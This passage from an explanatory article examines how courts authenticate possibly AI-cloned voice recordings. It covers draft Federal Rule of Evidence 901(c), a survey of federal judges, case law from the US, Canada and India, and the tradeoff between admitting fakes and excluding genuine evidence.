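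Rule 901(b)(5) therefore still works for recordings that nobody disputes, and for disputes about which of several people spoke. It should not be enough to authenticate a recording once someone has produced real evidence of cloning. Congress or the courts could fix part of this problem by changing "satisfies" in Rule 901(b) to "may satisfy", which would leave judges free to reject a witness's identification of a voice. But the change would give them no guidance on when to do so.

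### Two errors and the trade between them

A court can mistakenly admit a fabricated recording or discard a genuine one. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with cheap software, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse, where a judge would sign a restraining order "every single time". Discarding a genuine recording would leave a woman unprotected if her violent husband threatened her and then falsely claimed that she had cloned his voice. Claiming that AI made a recording, whether or not it did, is called the deepfake defence.

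Requiring more proof from the party offering a recording keeps out more fakes, but also more genuine recordings. Suppose, with invented figures, that opponents challenge 1,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake. Under the present standard, the jury hears all of them. If the judge instead requires proof that a recording is probably genuine, 70 of the fakes are excluded, but so are 300 of the 900 genuine recordings, because the parties offering them have lost a phone or a witness has died.

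A third option is to require that proof only after the challenger produces some evidence of forgery. Suppose challengers can do this for 60 of the fakes and 45 of the genuine recordings, and the judge then excludes the same proportions of these as before. The jury hears the 40 fakes for which challengers had no evidence and 18 of the other 60.

| Rule | Fakes the jury hears | Genuine recordings the jury never hears |
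|---|---|---|
| Low standard for every recording | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Higher standard after any challenge | 30 | 300 |
| Higher standard only after initial evidence | 58 | 15 |

The court loses more than four genuine recordings for every fake it keeps out under the second rule, but only about one genuine recording for every three fakes under the third. This advantage depends on how well the first step separates fakes from genuine recordings. If challengers could find evidence against only 20 of the 100 fakes, the jury would hear 86 of them, and the third rule would do little more than the present one.

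The second rule would also attract more false challenges, because a party loses nothing by calling a recording fake. The harm from an error depends on which side offers the recording. An innocent person could be convicted if the court admits a fake recording from the prosecution, or if it excludes the defence's genuine recording of the real culprit confessing.

### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

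The federal committee has drafted a rule of the third kind, Rule 901(c). It is not law. The version in Furman's report to the committee's parent body would work like this:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated a recording, in whole or in part, gives the other side reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise.
2. That party presents evidence from which a reasonable person could find that AI fabricated it. Without such evidence, the ordinary low standard applies.
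3. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the recording has to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.
4. If the judge is persuaded, the jury hears the recording and can still reject it.

The second step is needed because a denial alone proves very little. Suppose 95 of 100 innocent suspects would say a cloned recording was fake, and 50 of 100 guilty suspects would say the same about a genuine one. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of a fake, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

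The suspect in the shopkeeper's case has some evidence beyond his denial. His speech was available online, so someone could have cloned his voice. The rival's threat is evidence of a motive, and the suspect's phone has no record of a call to the shop. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether this evidence is enough to support a finding of fabrication. A record of the rival's account at a cloning service would almost certainly be enough, and a flag from a detector validated for such calls might be too.

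At the third step, the partner's recognition would no longer be enough. According to the draft's explanatory note, the examples in Rule 901(b), such as testimony from a witness with knowledge, meet only the ordinary standard, and such a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is authentic. The prosecution would need evidence such as the phone company's log or a documented history of the file.

A recording can meet the "more likely than not" standard despite considerable doubt. In the earlier example with three explanations, a judge who accepted the 57 per cent probability that the suspect spoke would let the jury hear the voicemail, but one who started from a stronger case for cloning, and so arrived at 28 per cent, would exclude it.

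Draft Rule 901(c) covers only generative AI, so hand editing would not trigger the higher standard. That could matter a great deal in a case like the one in Pikesville, where the forger may have built the rant by editing alone. Capra accepts that the wording may cover too little, but he prefers this to a rule that would catch harmless tools such as sharpening filters. He also expects standard tools to expose older kinds of fakes more easily. He may be right about crude splices, but a person falsely accused with one deserves the same protection as a person falsely accused with an AI fake.

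Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman have proposed a different second step, described in NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025). If a jury could reasonably find that a recording was an AI fake, it would be admissible only if its value as evidence outweighed the harm to the party challenging it. This would let a judge consider how damaging a fake threat in the suspect's voice could be. But the rule is vaguer than a test of probability, so judges might reach different decisions about similar recordings.

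Rebecca Delfino wants judges instead of juries to decide whether evidence is authentic, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. She points to research suggesting that jurors cannot really detect deepfakes. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found that people with legal training did no better, so the change would help only if judges relied on records and expert evidence more than on what they hear.

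These three researchers propose their own rule, according to a summary on Legal Theory Blog. The challenger would have to give a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI, and the other side would then have to prove authenticity to the judge. Courts would routinely consider technical screening, the recording's origin, its chain of custody and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive. The first step sounds easier than the committee's, because a challenger can explain a good reason for suspicion before having evidence to prove it.

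### A survey of federal judges

The committee has been unsure whether the problem is common enough to need a rule, so it asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to survey judges. In January 2026, 931 judges replied, or 45 per cent of those asked. Only 15 reported that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges in two years. Of the 13 trial and magistrate judges among the 15, nine had seen them only in civil cases.

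The survey counted challenges to recordings, so its total includes genuine recordings that somebody called fake and omits successful fakes that nobody suspected. One reply described a case in which an informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person because of it. The government dropped the case without explanation, leaving no trace of the forgery in the court file. The falsehood came out only later, when a judge in Texas sentenced the informant for obstruction. It is unclear from the memo whether the informant used AI, but an AI fake could disappear from the record in the same way.

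The fakes that courts catch may be unusually bad ones. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge noticed that a supposed witness on video spoke in a monotone and that her mouth did not match her words. Capra calls the video one of the worst deepfakes ever. The judge dismissed the whole case as a punishment. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them.

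None of this shows that undetected fakes are common. The survey's low total is good evidence that challenges were rare in federal courts in 2024 and 2025, but not that forgeries are rare in American courts as a whole. The survey covered federal judges, who handle few restraining orders and almost no custody disputes. In those cases, people have strong motives to forge a voice, and there is little time to check a recording.

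Of the 889 judges who had not faced a challenge, 487 wanted to amend the rules. Only five of the 15 who had faced one agreed, although that group is too small to support a firm conclusion. Answers about the first step of Rule 901(c) also differed. Among judges who had not faced a challenge, 82 per cent would require some initial evidence from the challenger. Of the 17 respondents who described what they had done, including two who had not said whether they had faced a challenge, nine had required none.

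### Waiting for more cases

In May 2026 the committee decided to keep Rule 901(c) ready but not to propose it yet. Furman explains that courts had dealt with few deepfakes, despite all the commentary. Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) describes the decision as a dramatic delay. The decision pleased those who think judges already have what they need, a position Riana Pfefferkorn took in 2020 and still holds, according to Starling Lab (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI* notes that the feared "tsunami" of courtroom deepfakes has not arrived.

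Before the meeting, Capra had made a sensible argument for publishing the draft anyway. Approval that spring would have led to a rule in December 2028 at the earliest, and the committee could have withdrawn the draft if the year of public comment turned up no problem. The committee did not publish it, so December 2029 is now probably the earliest date. A rule that takes three years to make is hard to time well if lawmakers wait for clear evidence of harm.

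The committee returned to the subject in Boston in October. A symposium was to consider whether draft Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). Rule 901(c) remains a draft, and Law360 reports that officials are edging towards shelving the AI project, which suggests that publication for comment is not close.

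### Who can afford to challenge a recording

A requirement for initial evidence favours people who can pay to find it. Of the 679 surveyed judges who described the evidence they would want, only 22 named expert evidence as the minimum, and 283 would accept something modest such as an affidavit. But two of the eight judges who had actually required initial evidence wanted an expert. A federal judge can authorise public money for an expert if a poor defendant needs one, though the defendant's lawyer may have to show the need before any expert has looked at the file.

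The other side may also hold the evidence a party needs to show fabrication. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant in California said that someone had altered or fabricated wiretap recordings, possibly with AI, and asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The judge refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings and the defendant could make his argument to the jury. Capra dislikes leaving the argument to the jury because it invites unsupported claims at trial. Relying on the government to authenticate the recordings is at least as troubling for Rule 901(c). A defendant who can find evidence of tampering only by inspecting the equipment cannot produce it if the court requires that evidence before allowing the inspection.

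In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino claimed that somebody had inserted speech into video of his encounter with security staff. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the footage. The police filed a declaration from a systems administrator, and the casino filed a report from a forensic analyst. The judge watched the footage, found no sign of alteration and noted that the plaintiff had offered nothing in reply. The judge may well have been right, but a person who couldn't afford an analyst might also have had nothing to offer, even if the claim were true. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* singles out cases with self-represented litigants as especially challenging.

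The higher standard can also hurt poor people when they are the ones offering the recording. If a wealthy landlord hired an expert who raised doubts about the tenant's voicemail, she would have to prove that it was probably genuine. Judges could reduce both problems by accepting a specific reason for suspicion as the first step, ordering access to original files early, and appointing a neutral examiner in cases where the recording matters most.

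### Bare claims in Iowa, New York and Ontario

In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa man on trial for sexual abuse argued that a video of the act might be a deepfake. The appeals court upheld the video's admission because circumstantial evidence had authenticated it, it showed no signs of AI, and he had pointed to no evidence that it was fake. He would have failed at the first step of the new Rule 901(c), so the video would have been admitted under that rule too. The Iowa court did treat the deepfake claim as a matter of weight for the jury, and he had argued at trial, without support, that the video was fake.

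By contrast, New York's highest court held by four votes to three in February 2026 that nobody had properly authenticated the videos in *Matter of M.S.* The videos, which a family court had seen, appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The furniture matched the real room, but the majority found such matches less convincing now that forgers build fakes from real pictures. It also pointed to the technical skills of a person who had kept the videos.

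The majority was right about the furniture, and the same reasoning applies to a cloned voice, which sounds right because its maker started from the real one. But as the dissenting judges objected, having the skill and opportunity to make a fake is not evidence that someone made one. One of them, Judge Singas, contrasted the decision with draft Rule 901(c), which would have required the challenger to present evidence of fabrication before the court looked into it. If the videos were real, the error could harm a child.

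The Canadian Judicial Council has new guidance for judges on fabricated evidence and false claims that genuine evidence is fake. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the guidance creates no new law and binds no court. Under the guidance, judges should test a claim of fakery against the other evidence, rather than accept it because the technology exists or dismiss it out of hand. The guidance cites two Ontario decisions from 2025, *R. v. Medow* and *R. v. Cheng*. In *Medow*, the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

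The Canadian approach resembles the Iowa court's and leaves more to the judge than Rule 901(c) would. That flexibility helps a poor defendant whose suspicion is reasonable but hard to document. It also makes a judge's requirements harder to predict.

### When laboratories answer different questions: the Manipur tapes

India's Supreme Court may have to choose between two laboratories' reports, which none of these courts had to do. Petitioners say leaked tapes captured N. Biren Singh, then chief minister of Manipur, claiming a part in the ethnic violence that began there in 2023. His government called the tapes doctored. Truth Labs, a private laboratory, reported a 93 per cent probability that the voice was his. In late 2025 the National Forensic Sciences University, a state institution, reported signs of editing in the clips it had received. It considered them unfit for voice comparison and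 gave no opinion on the speaker.

The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because an edited recording can still contain a voice that closely resembles Singh's, and even words he spoke. Truth Labs' 93 per cent also depends on prior odds, which are for the court to set. The university's caution was reasonable if the clips were incomplete copies. In January 2026 the court ordered the complete recordings sent to the university, which was a better response than choosing between the two reports.

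### Whether the deepfake defence persuades people

Defence lawyers have begun to use the deepfake defence, according to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*. Experts disagree about how jurors will respond. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), Hany Farid says that a false claim that police body-camera footage is fake could seem credible in places where people distrust the police. Runyon says in *AI evidence in jury trials* (2025) that jurors tend to treat AI output as factual and authentic. Both could be right, since jurors may believe a fake that fits their view of the case and doubt a genuine recording that conflicts with it.

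According to Legal Theory Blog, participants in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's experiment were too ready to accept synthetic audio and images as genuine, and too ready to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated. This suggests that the deepfake defence would be harder to make against a voicemail than against a video. But nobody in the experiment argued that an item was fake, so it did not measure the effect of a lawyer's argument.

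The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such claims in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of a scandal involving a politician. Politicians who falsely called a written story misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing, but the claim made little difference when participants saw video of the politician. The study did not test audio alone. It also differed from a trial, where jurors hear an opponent's reply and a judge's instructions before they decide.

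The evidence from real trials is only anecdotal. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, suggested that some of the evidence might be deepfaked. The jury convicted Reffitt on every count, but there was so much other evidence that the verdict is only weak evidence of how jurors respond to this argument. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, on the grounds that he is a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called that position deeply troubling, because any famous person could use it to disown their words.

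Judges can already limit unsupported arguments. The note to Rule 901(c) cites a federal appeals court that upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the case. It also cites a New York court that overturned a judgment for the defendant after his lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Judges can use these powers to stop a lawyer from telling jurors that no recording should be believed. The powers should not stop the suspect from testifying that he never left the voicemail, and his lawyer could then ask the jury to believe him.
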